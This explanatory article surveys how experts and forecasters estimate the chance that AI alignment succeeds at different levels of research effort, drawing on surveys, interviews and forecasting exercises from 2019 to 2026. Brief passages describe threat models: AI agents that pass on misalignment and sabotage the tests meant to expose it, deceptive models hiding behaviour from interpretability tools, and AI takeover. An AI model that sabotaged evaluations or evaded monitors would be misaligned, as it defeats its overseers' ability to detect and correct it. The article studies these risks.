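# Expert and forecaster judgments of whether AI alignment will succeed, given different amounts of research

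## What it means to judge alignment's chances at a given level of research

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is highly capable. Nobody knows whether this will succeed for systems far more capable than people, so surveys, interviews and forecasting tournaments have collected probability estimates. Estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1 percent to above 90 percent. They vary partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because most of the questions don't specify how much safety research, time and caution to assume, so respondents make different assumptions.

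Definitions of alignment vary a little. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies turning their AI research over to AI systems, quotes two. One defines alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and the other as having systems that stay reliably under human control, reflect human values and help people guide later development. Whether a system does what its developers or users intend is a narrower standard and easier to ask about. A system that carried out a tyrant's orders would meet that standard but fail the "right thing" test.

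The fear is that a misaligned system would act against people's wishes and be too capable for them to stop. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, warned that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could lead to humanity losing power or dying out. Such outcomes are usually called existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Survey questions differ in wording, and some cover only extinction, which should produce lower probability estimates.

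*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes one way of losing control of AI, in which a company lets AI agents run most of its AI research. If those agents are misaligned, they can pass the flaw on to the next system and sabotage the tests that would have exposed it. The company then deploys this more capable successor, and the process repeats. According to the same paper, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Tests that miss so large a difference can't be used to estimate the odds of success either, so people rely on judgment.

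Failed alignment and catastrophe are separate events. A misaligned system may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, or its developers may notice the problem in time, so someone who thinks alignment will probably fail can still put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent. A perfectly aligned system can also do enormous damage if its owner wants it to.

### Effort levels and the curve behind a single number

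An effort level is the amount of safety research, time and caution that respondents are asked to assume. Without one, "how likely is success?" has no single answer, because the chance of success depends on the effort made. When a podcast colleague asked Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, for his "P(doom)" (slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe), he replied that it would depend on how the question was made precise. *Different senses of alignment by default*, a forum essay, points out that some people, including the analyst Liron Shapira, state their P(doom) on the assumption that no special policy response occurs. Their estimates aren't directly comparable with those of people who expect governments to step in, because the two groups are answering different questions.

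Shapira's figure is a conditional probability: the probability of an outcome on the assumption that some condition holds. An unconditional probability is a person's overall estimate, averaged over every effort level they think possible. To get from one to the other, multiply the chance of success at each effort level by the chance that the world ends up at that level, and add the results. With three levels, and reading the upright bar as "given":

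P(success) = P(low) × P(success | low) + P(medium) × P(success | medium) + P(high) × P(success | high)

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, agree on how hard the world is likely to try and disagree on what trying achieves.

| Effort level | Chance of that level | Ruth's chance of success | Omar's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
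| High | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Overall | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Omar's total is 0.1125 + 0.35 + 0.2375, which comes to 0.70. A survey that asked Ruth and Omar for one number each would record the same answer from both. But Ruth thinks that going from low effort to high effort would not change the chance of success, while Omar thinks it would more than double it. Ruth's view makes sense for someone who gives a 70 percent chance that alignment is easy and a 30 percent chance that it is impossible.

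If a treaty or a large research programme shifted the chances of low, medium and high effort to 10, 40 and 50 percent, Ruth's overall estimate would stay at 70 percent and Omar's would rise to 80. This assumes that bringing about high effort has the same effect as learning that it has happened, which it may not. The value of the treaty or programme depends on which of them is right, but a reader couldn't detect their disagreement from their original overall estimates.

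People can also give different overall estimates when they agree about alignment. Lena gives alignment the same chances as Omar at every effort level, but she expects companies and governments to try less. She puts the probabilities of low, medium and high effort at 60, 30 and 10 percent, which makes her overall estimate 57.5 percent. Someone comparing that with Omar's 70 percent could wrongly conclude that Lena thinks alignment is harder.

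A person's success-against-effort curve shows the probability of success they assign to each level of effort, from none to very large. Ruth's curve is flat, while Omar's rises with effort. Curves from real people are rare. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) comes close to providing one. It describes five levels of political will and, for the two ends of the range, estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort.

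The five positions in *Different senses of alignment by default* are also easiest to understand as curves showing the chance of success at each level of research. Some people believe that advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it, so their curve is high and flat. Others trust the market's demand for safe products, or the market plus ordinary conscientiousness among lab staff and ordinary regulation, so their curves are already near the top at the level of effort they expect anyway. People who consider alignment "tractable" expect failure without special effort and success with a feasible amount of it, so their curve climbs steeply in the middle. Those who consider it intractable expect research to raise the curve very little unless governments radically curtail the development of more capable AI. The essay assigns the tractable view a probability of a little under 50 percent.

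### What counts as effort, and how much there is now

Drawing such a curve requires a unit for the horizontal axis, and the questions use at least five.

Money is the simplest measure of how much research is being done. The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of (mainly philanthropic) funders, add up to roughly $0.55 billion for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion or so in 2026. One funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the first figure and $1 billion of the second. These totals are rough because they count some grants twice where one funder gives through another, include policy work and other things besides alignment, and leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in generative AI alone at $33.9 billion in 2024, about sixty times the safety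 funders' total for the following year. The baseline also changes quickly. A question written in 2025 about doubling safety funding would have described less money than funders expected to give in 2026.

Researcher-years, meaning one person's work for one year, are closer to what produces results. The workforce is small by most accounts. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed from company staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Publications suggest a broader and faster-growing field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers at the venues it examined) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Both can be true, because an academic who writes one safety paper among ten adds to the paper count but isn't included in any safety headcount.

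One survey of safety researchers set its effort level at ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years, or two million researcher-years. If a plane holds 300 people, Olson's workforce would need more than six thousand years to match that. On *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a forum page where readers guessed at the results, one reader changed their own answer to 4 percent after reading the note that explained the effort level. The reader also found the question odd, because so many people with so much time would surely drift into moral philosophy, political science and governance, and if somebody forbade that, they would do it anyway and label it technical safety. At very large amounts, one can no longer increase "technical research" while holding the rest of the world fixed.

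A third measure is the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Because the pledge was based on what the company had in 2023, it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. The team probably never received even that much, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Forecasters who treat announced effort as actual effort will overestimate how much alignment research is being done.

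Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an imaginary lab divides its compute. At "full speed" the lab gives 50 percent to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share supports twice as much safety work half a year later. Taking extra safety compute from customers doesn't change when more capable systems arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. In the model, halving capability research's share slows that research less than proportionally, to about 71 percent of its former pace. A question that specifies only that safety gets 20 percent of compute therefore leaves open whether safety researchers also get more time.

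The modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent with a moderate sacrifice by customers, spent early. The same policy lowers it from 25 to 14 percent in a version that starts with less risk. Gan presents these results as a scenario built from risk judgments, so they are not independent evidence for anyone's curve. They illustrate that the same effort can remove 24 percentage points of risk for a pessimist and 11 for an optimist, even if the two agree about how safety research works.

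Lead time is the months or years that a developer or government can spend on safety before it must build more capable AI. Greenblatt separates the plans by lead time, which is about ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company uses its own lead over rivals. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates during a slowdown, but each extra month of using a dangerous system adds to the risk that it goes wrong.

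Some questions specify political coordination instead, such as a treaty. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the US and Chinese governments act together so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The world could do a lot of safety research in those ten extra years, or fairly little. Coordination raises the odds mostly through what people do with the extra time, so two respondents told to assume the same treaty may picture very different amounts of research.

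### Who gives the estimates, and how

Domain experts are people recruited for their knowledge of AI or AI risk, regardless of their forecasting record. They include machine-learning researchers who have never worked on safety as well as people who work only on safety. People in the second group often chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so a sample of them will tend to give higher estimates of risk.

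Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, whose answers arrive soon enough to score. They are practiced at weighing evidence and calibrating their confidence, but usually have no special knowledge of AI. How well their accuracy carries over to events that are decades away and have no close precedent is debatable.

Elicitation is any structured way of getting people to state probabilities. The most common form is the survey, which reaches many people cheaply but gives them little chance to ask what a question means. A reviewer questionnaire requires more thought from fewer people. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked readers of a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to assign rough probabilities to claims that the questionnaire described as imprecise. The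 reasoning was that even a rough number is better than "plausible" or "significant risk", because two readers can agree on those words when one means 5 percent and the other means 50 percent.

Interviews bring out the reasons behind people's answers but make the answers harder to compare. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of loosely structured conversations with 17 people, warns that framing effects probably influenced the responses. It also cautions that respondents who didn't express a view did not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every conversation.

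In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on a common set of questions, usually exchange arguments, and revise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes panels that combine experts with skilled forecasters, building on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute also works on ways to encourage truthful answers to long-range questions. It organises adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and conditional policy forecasts, which ask for the probability of an outcome if a government adopts a given policy. Of these formats, conditional forecasts come closest to asking for two points on the curve that relates a person's probability of alignment succeeding to the amount of research done.

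## Surveys of safety researchers, including one that specified a huge research effort

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions, one of which specified an enormous research effort, to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are among the field's most pessimistic. Forty-four people replied. Bensinger published the totals and many of the respondents' comments in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). The comments matter as much as the totals because respondents interpreted the same condition in very different ways.

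### Two questions and 44 answers

The question about research was how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity does too little technical AI safety research. Under an accompanying note, respondents were to judge what counts as too little by comparing our future with that of a world as similar as possible, except that civilisation makes a huge effort on technical safety. The example was the two million researcher-years already mentioned (ten thousand well-coordinated researchers for 200 years), all completed well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). The years would be subjective, because the researchers would work as whole-brain emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains that could run much faster than the originals. Respondents were also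 to assume that the emulation technology changes nothing else about the world.

For the misalignment question, respondents estimated how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The question specified no level of research effort, so the answers are unconditional probabilities. Bensinger asked both questions because someone might think misalignment would stay dangerous even after the huge research effort, and so give a lower probability for the research question.

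The median answers were 20 percent for the research question and 30 percent for the misalignment question, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Individual answers varied widely. One respondent gave probabilities of 1.9 and 2 percent, another gave 98 and 96, and a third gave ranges (10 to 50 percent and 10 to 90 percent) that Bensinger left off his chart. Some of the variation was between employers. The five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 70 percent on research and 80 on misalignment, while those who named another employer averaged about 19 and 28.

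The answers were lower than Bensinger had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like the one in the research question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 (58 percent) technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations gave a probability that high. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. Bensinger thought the field had changed since 2017, but also that he should have hedged his prediction more.

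Only 38 percent of the people Bensinger contacted replied, and 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name an employer, so it's unknown how well they represent the field. MIRI staff made up about 15 percent of the people he contacted and 19 percent of the respondents who named an employer. Respondents also knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and some had followed the online argument that prompted the survey. He advised against drawing strong conclusions.

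### Why the gap is not the risk left over

Subtracting one median from the other may not reliably estimate the risk that would remain after two million researcher-years of work. If misalignment has a 30 percent chance of ruining the future, and too little research has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the subtraction leaves 10 percent. That would imply a 90 percent chance that alignment succeeds at that effort level.

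Medians can't be subtracted in this way, because the respondent with the median answer to one question is usually not the respondent with the median answer to the other. The five MIRI employees are a good example. By their mean answers, misalignment is 10 percentage points more likely to ruin the future than a lack of research. By their medians (80 percent on research, 70 on misalignment) it is 10 points less likely. The pairs of answers that Bensinger printed beside respondents' comments show the same problem on a larger scale. There are 19 such pairs, with medians of 25 percent on research and 50 on misalignment. That is a difference of 25 points, yet the median gap within a pair is only 5. (People with high estimates commented more often, so these pairs run higher than the full set.)

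Subtracting the mean answers gives the average gap between people's answers on misalignment and research, which was about 10 points across the whole survey. But even one person's gap doesn't measure the misalignment risk they think would remain after enough research, because the research question covers every drastic loss that enough technical research would have prevented, including losses unrelated to misalignment. Suppose that Nadia and Tomas both answer 20 percent on research and 30 percent on misalignment, for different reasons.

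| Kind of loss | Nadia | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| From misalignment, and the huge effort would have prevented it | 20% | 10% |
| From misalignment, and the huge effort would not have prevented it | 10% | 20% |
| From something else, and the huge effort would have prevented it | 0% | 10% |
| **Answer on research** (top row plus third row) | 20% | 20% |
| **Answer on misalignment** (top row plus second row) | 30% | 30% |

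Tomas expects twice as much misalignment risk to survive the huge effort as Nadia does, and the survey would record them as identical. In general:

misalignment answer − research answer = misalignment losses that the effort would not prevent − other losses that it would prevent

The gap equals the leftover risk only for someone who, like Nadia, puts nothing in the third row. Many respondents did put something there. In 5 of the 19 published pairs, the research answer is higher, so subtracting would give a negative leftover risk. One of these respondents (10 percent on research, 5 on misalignment) reasoned that a massive effort might also fix coordination failures, and therefore dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. Another (73 and 70) was thinking of existential risks from AI that have technical solutions but aren't alignment problems.

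Respondents' comments suggest that not all of them took both questions literally. If they had, the average gap would mean that they expected, on average, at least 10 points of misalignment risk to remain after the effort, because the remaining risk equals the gap plus the value in the third row, which can't be negative.

The answer to the research question is more useful on its own, with nothing subtracted from it. It is roughly how much a respondent thinks the chance of success would rise if the research effort grew from the level they expect to ten thousand researchers. The MIRI staff were the most pessimistic about what would happen but also the most hopeful about what research on this scale could achieve, since they attributed most of the danger to the world not doing enough of it. This is the judgment of five people about an effort that nobody will make, and it implies little about the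 value of doubling the present field.

A low answer to the research question is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that there is little risk to begin with or that research alone would reduce the risk only a little. The respondent who gave 1.9 percent saw hardly any risk for research to remove. Another answered 20 percent on the research question and 90 percent on the misalignment question, reasoning that technical safety research is necessary but that survival also requires a major effort on a much broader set of problems.

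### How respondents read the condition

One respondent, who answered 15 percent on research and 30 percent on misalignment, pointed out that the ten thousand researchers could either spend 200 years building the first AGI themselves, thinking carefully about safety throughout, or do the research and hand a blueprint to whoever is building AGI, who might not follow it. The respondent assumed the researchers would hand over a blueprint. If they had been the builders, the respondent would have raised the answer on research to about the same as the one on misalignment.

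Several others also worried about the handover. Someone who gave 10 and 12 percent said the difference was small because the people who build AGI might ignore the research's recommendations. Someone who gave 20 and 50 percent thought that work on deployment was very important and took "technical research" to exclude it. For these people, part of the gap between the two answers reflects the risk that good research goes unused. More research wouldn't reduce that risk much, though better management or regulation might.

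The respondent who answered 26 and 66 percent gave three reasons for the gap. The developer might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always make a system less capable, in which case competition would push developers to do without it. And solving alignment might be impossible. Only the last reason concerns the limits of research, and we can't tell from the survey how much of the 40-point gap it accounts for. Another respondent, who answered 15 and 50 percent, explained that alignment might be impossible because human preferences are so incoherent that no AI could satisfy them, since whatever it did would partly shape what people ended up wanting.

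Respondents also differed in how they treated governance, and not all of them followed Bensinger's instruction to hold the rest of the world fixed. One respondent, who gave 25 and 30 percent, inferred that a civilisation making so large an effort must be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, and thought this slack would remove the vast majority of the risk. The respondent who gave 20 and 90 percent counted only the technical research and assumed the other necessary work would be left undone. Much of the difference between their gaps, 5 points and 70 points, may come from what each assumed about the world beyond the research. A third, who gave 20 percent for both, expected a world with that much safety work to spend far more on governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to account for this.

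Some respondents assumed a different level of effort from the one specified. The respondent who gave 50 percent on research and 70 on misalignment was picturing alignment research going "much better" than it is, rather than an ideal effort by a whole civilisation. The misalignment question was also ambiguous. One person answered 50 percent but would have said 15 on a narrower reading, because the broad one seemed to include futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to do what people want. The narrower reading would have cut the gap between that person's two answers from 40 points to 5.

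It was also unclear how bad a future had to be to count as "drastically" worse. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, on the effective altruism movement's forum, said that the phrase could be relative or absolute. Bensinger counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe, while other commenters thought the term usually meant that very little of the potential survives. He agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again. He also thought that the threshold would make little difference to the answers of people who expect an AI catastrophe to destroy nearly everything. Respondents who gave high estimates likely expect this, but it is less obvious that those who gave low ones do.

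### A survey that took effort away

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) had already asked about a change in the other direction. The survey went to 135 people at safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied, a much higher response rate than Bensinger's. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent.

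They then asked for the same probability in an otherwise unchanged world where AI safety and governance receive no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, three overlapping movements from which much of the field had grown. The median rose to 25 percent and the mean to 32. On average, respondents thought these movements' future work would remove about 9 percentage points of risk. Many respondents belonged to the movements, so they were partly estimating the value of their own careers. The scenario removes governance work as well as technical research, and keeps whatever companies, governments and other academics would do.

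The two surveys' overall estimates are too far apart to join into one curve, with the 2020 survey supplying the low-effort end and Bensinger's the high-effort end. Bensinger's median for misalignment alone was three times the 2020 median for all AI catastrophes, including those from deliberate misuse. MIRI employees made up more of Bensinger's sample, which explains part of the gap. Only 1 of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked there. But Bensinger's respondents who named other employers still had a median of 26 percent for misalignment.

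The answer format may have contributed to the discrepancy. Bensinger let people write any number, whereas the 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90. He suspected that having so many low options made low answers seem normal. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two groups, and readers who discussed the discrepancy at the time still found it puzzling after listing every cause they could think of.

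Carlier and colleagues also asked which kinds of catastrophe would be most likely if one occurred. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, with war, misuse and unlisted scenarios accounting for much of the rest. On that estimate, solving alignment would remove about half of the risk. The median respondent rated their confidence in these answers at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

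### Whether research is on track, and what success would involve

In 2024, the technology consultancy AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers how far they agreed with a series of statements. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that most did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI. "Somewhat disagree" was the most common answer. Respondents also doubted that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

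The "on track" wording comes closer to specifying an effort level than most questions do, because it assumes that the field carries on as it is and sets AGI as the deadline. But the answers don't give a probability, since a researcher who gives current work a 40 percent chance of success and one who gives it 2 percent could both answer "somewhat disagree." Respondents could also disagree either because they think research is going badly or because they expect AGI too soon. The second was probably not the main reason in 2024, since most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, although they wrongly guessed that most of their colleagues did.

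Berg and colleagues concluded that the field should try more neglected approaches, as AE Studio itself was doing, but the finding would support a slowdown equally well. They recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, and most were under 30. The answers also predate more than two years of rapid change in the systems that researchers are trying to align.

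Euan McLean asked 17 people what a successful safety effort would do, in interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Neither "on track" nor Bensinger's huge research effort specifies this. McLean asked his interviewees to imagine that the safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe that AI would have caused if the community had done nothing, and to say what the community had done.

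People could give more than one answer. Eight mentioned technical solutions, and five of them meant thorough safety tests for the most advanced models. Seven mentioned regulation, although two others were unenthusiastic about it. Six mentioned spreading safety tools and a sense of danger among AI developers, four mentioned a better basic understanding of AI, and three mentioned a slowdown. Even the technical answers often depended on someone else's cooperation, because a test that catches a dangerous model helps only if the company or a regulator keeps the model from being released. An effort level defined purely by technical research would leave out much of what these people thought might save the world.

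McLean's question was worded on the assumption that effort made the difference, so the answers can't show how likely that is. They do show where respondents thought the difficulty lies. Ben Cottier wanted to gain time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies, but he expected people to find a safe way of building AGI eventually if they had enough time to try many approaches. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 percent and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5 percent. More alignment research would do little about the inequality.

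McLean chose his interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, but all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He approached several people at MIRI, but none were available. The interviews therefore don't include the group that had raised the averages in Bensinger's survey. McLean regretted this, particularly because many of his interviewees criticised MIRI.

### Safety leaders and alignment researchers in 2026

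In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in the field, answered a survey, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more.

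The question didn't specify how much research would be done. The median attendee gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2033, which suggests that many were imagining less than a decade of further research. The 25 percent also isn't an estimate of alignment failure. Some attendees didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. One thought extinction was less than 10 percent likely but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not be bad.

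The organisers also asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on them. When attendees could choose up to three sub-fields that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

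This is only weak evidence that the leaders think alignment is going well. A question about the next dollar measures how much they think spending beyond the present level would improve the chance of success, compared with extra spending on other problems. People would give a low answer if they thought alignment was nearly solved, hopeless, or already getting most of the money. Some may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. Attendees who wrote memos for the event broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding, so extra money might buy less research than a survey question about funding would suggest.

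The attendees were self-selected, like most samples of safety specialists. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose probability of catastrophe *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes as effectively zero, would be unlikely to attend. One critic estimated that the attendees came from a cluster representing perhaps 30 percent of serious thinking about AI safety. The critic added that the organisers' reading list had promoted work on human takeovers, the problem that then ranked first. Someone on the organisers' side replied that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

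Later in 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran two online polls on narrower disputes. In June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* whether robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One voter, Michael Dickens, objected that no current approach would work. Brazilek replied that Dickens belonged on the "disagree" side with people who think that adjusting a model after pretraining is sufficient, so the most and least hopeful voters gave the same answer.

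Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) first put most of the statements in July's follow-up, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, to a panel of researchers. CaML announced a panel of 15 in one version of the post, but its results post, *What is the alignment community thinking*, lists 14 names. None of the reported results is a probability that alignment will succeed. The closest concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by studying its internal workings. Among forum readers, 84 percent agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was nearly evenly divided. One panellist thought this would happen only if developers put strong training pressure on the model or gave it a lot of control over training, and that reasonable precautions would prevent it. That answer depends on how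 careful the developer is, which the statement didn't specify.

The panel also represents the field poorly. By one reader's count, about five of the 14 panel members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, and CaML accepted that the panel leaned towards s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). Another reader declined to take part because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant.

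The summit's attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought the problem could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Others thought that current models are meaningfully misaligned, and that the same flaws would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. Attendees also disagreed about automated alignment research, which is safety research done largely by AI systems. In their memos, some treated it as a workable strategy, and others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

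According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. This may partly reconcile the differing views, because people can accept that trend and still disagree about how much alignment the next generation of systems will need.

A few researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of McLean's interviewees, left his safety job because he thought that current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. His new estimate assumes that alignment research makes no further progress,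 whereas nearly all the other estimates collected in 2026 don't specify how much research they assume.

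## The view that ordinary effort will probably be enough

Some researchers expect alignment to succeed without a special campaign, because engineers and scientists will do most of the necessary work in their ordinary jobs. On this view, companies want AI systems that follow instructions because customers won't pay for ones that don't. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will fail in small ways before stronger ones can fail disastrously, and developers will notice and correct the cause.

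The fullest record of the view is *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, a set of conversations conducted in 2019 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop. Asya Bergal explained in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) that the group sought out relatively optimistic people. The interviews therefore aren't evidence of how common the view was.

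Three of the five interviewees worked on AI safety: Paul Christiano at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, both PhD students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The other two, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, doubted that such work deserved much effort at the time. *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* (Long, 2019) says that AI Impacts approached Davis for his expertise in AI and because he had written a critical review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people.

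### Why developers might solve the problem anyway

Shah's main reason for optimism, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), was that gradual progress lets people learn from failures. He pointed to the large amount of research that followed once someone noticed that AI systems weren't treating people fairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that researchers respond to visible problems, but not that companies wait for solutions, and failing to wait would be far more dangerous if a flaw could do irreversible damage.

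AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) gives a commercial reason for this view. Engineers often can't write down exactly what they want a robot to do, so they look for ways to let it learn by imitating people. Safety researchers worry about how to get information about what people want into a machine, and these engineers are working on a narrow version of that problem. Gleave thought that people who had never heard of AI safety were doing the vast majority of the relevant research.

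But Gleave also thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results, and he trusted other kinds of engineers more to get safety right. He expected the field to put little into reliability until it faced strong outside or commercial pressure. OpenAI is a later example of a company that wanted alignment but still seems to have put other things first. Its superalignment team probably never received the computing power it had been promised.

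Davis relied on standard engineering practice, in which designers assume that things will fail and build in safeguards. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he said it was not very difficult to build a robot that people can turn off and that can't stop them from doing so. He made exceptions for a system that is too disruptive to turn off, such as one running the power grid, and for a system that someone has maliciously designed to stay on.

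Competition could still push developers to take risks they would rather avoid. Shah replied that a developer who causes human extinction dies too, so a slightly better chance of winning a race isn't worth a slightly higher chance of extinction. A commenter on Bergal's forum post announcing the interview objected that most of the harm would fall on other people, since even China or India would bear less than half of the deaths and future generations would bear most of the loss. Shah agreed that developers would take less care than they should, and said this was why he worked on alignment, but he didn't think it made the risk high in absolute terms.

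Christiano was optimistic because many things would all have to go wrong for AI to turn out badly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he called the chances to escape harm "saving throws", a term from role-playing games. There might be no serious problem. If there is one, people might cope with it just by trying, or researchers might solve it in theory beforehand. If nobody solves it, people might choose not to build the dangerous systems. Even a misaligned AI might not be that bad.

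Christiano gave rough odds for two of these saving throws. He put the odds that a real problem exists at two to one, and the chance of a complete solution on paper at one in three or more. If the two are independent, the chance that there is a problem and nobody solves it on paper is at most 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent. For that to fall to 10 percent, roughly the loss he expected from failed alignment, the remaining saving throws would have to all fail together a bit less than a quarter of the time. Christiano stressed that he had made the numbers up. He pointed out that the chances aren't independent, because a civilisation too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous systems anyway.

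Christiano also argued that few things can each reduce the future's expected value by a tenth, since a hundred of them would leave almost nothing. When Rohin Shah summarised this in his newsletter, a reader replied that the argument is about where value comes from and gives little information about what is probable. Someone falling from a 90-storey building will almost certainly die, even though most of their expected future comes from the unlikely cases where a net catches them. If the reader is right, Christiano's argument may help people decide what to work on, but it isn't a reason to expect success.

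### The questions and the answers

The interviewers first asked whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort on reducing the risk from advanced AI. Only some interviewees then gave probabilities, and those aren't comparable.

The interviewers asked Gleave to imagine a world where effective altruists weren't pushing for AI safety and no separate safety movement existed outside AI research. He gave a 60 to 70 percent chance that advanced AI, if someone built it, would pose "a significant risk of harm". This is the probability of a risk rather than of a disaster, so it is less gloomy than it sounds next to the other four answers. If "significant" meant a one-in-ten chance of disaster, his answer would imply a 6 to 7 percent chance of disaster overall. In the same interview, he said he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even with no safety community.

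Davis questioned whether it made sense to ask about the risk "without significant additional effort". He said that without more work on AI there would be no risk, and that work on AI can't be cleanly separated from work on AI safety. The interviewer then asked him to imagine a world with no AI safety institutes and no concern about regulation. Davis thought AI could well be a significant threat in that world, almost entirely through misuse. He put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within 200 years at less than 1 percent.

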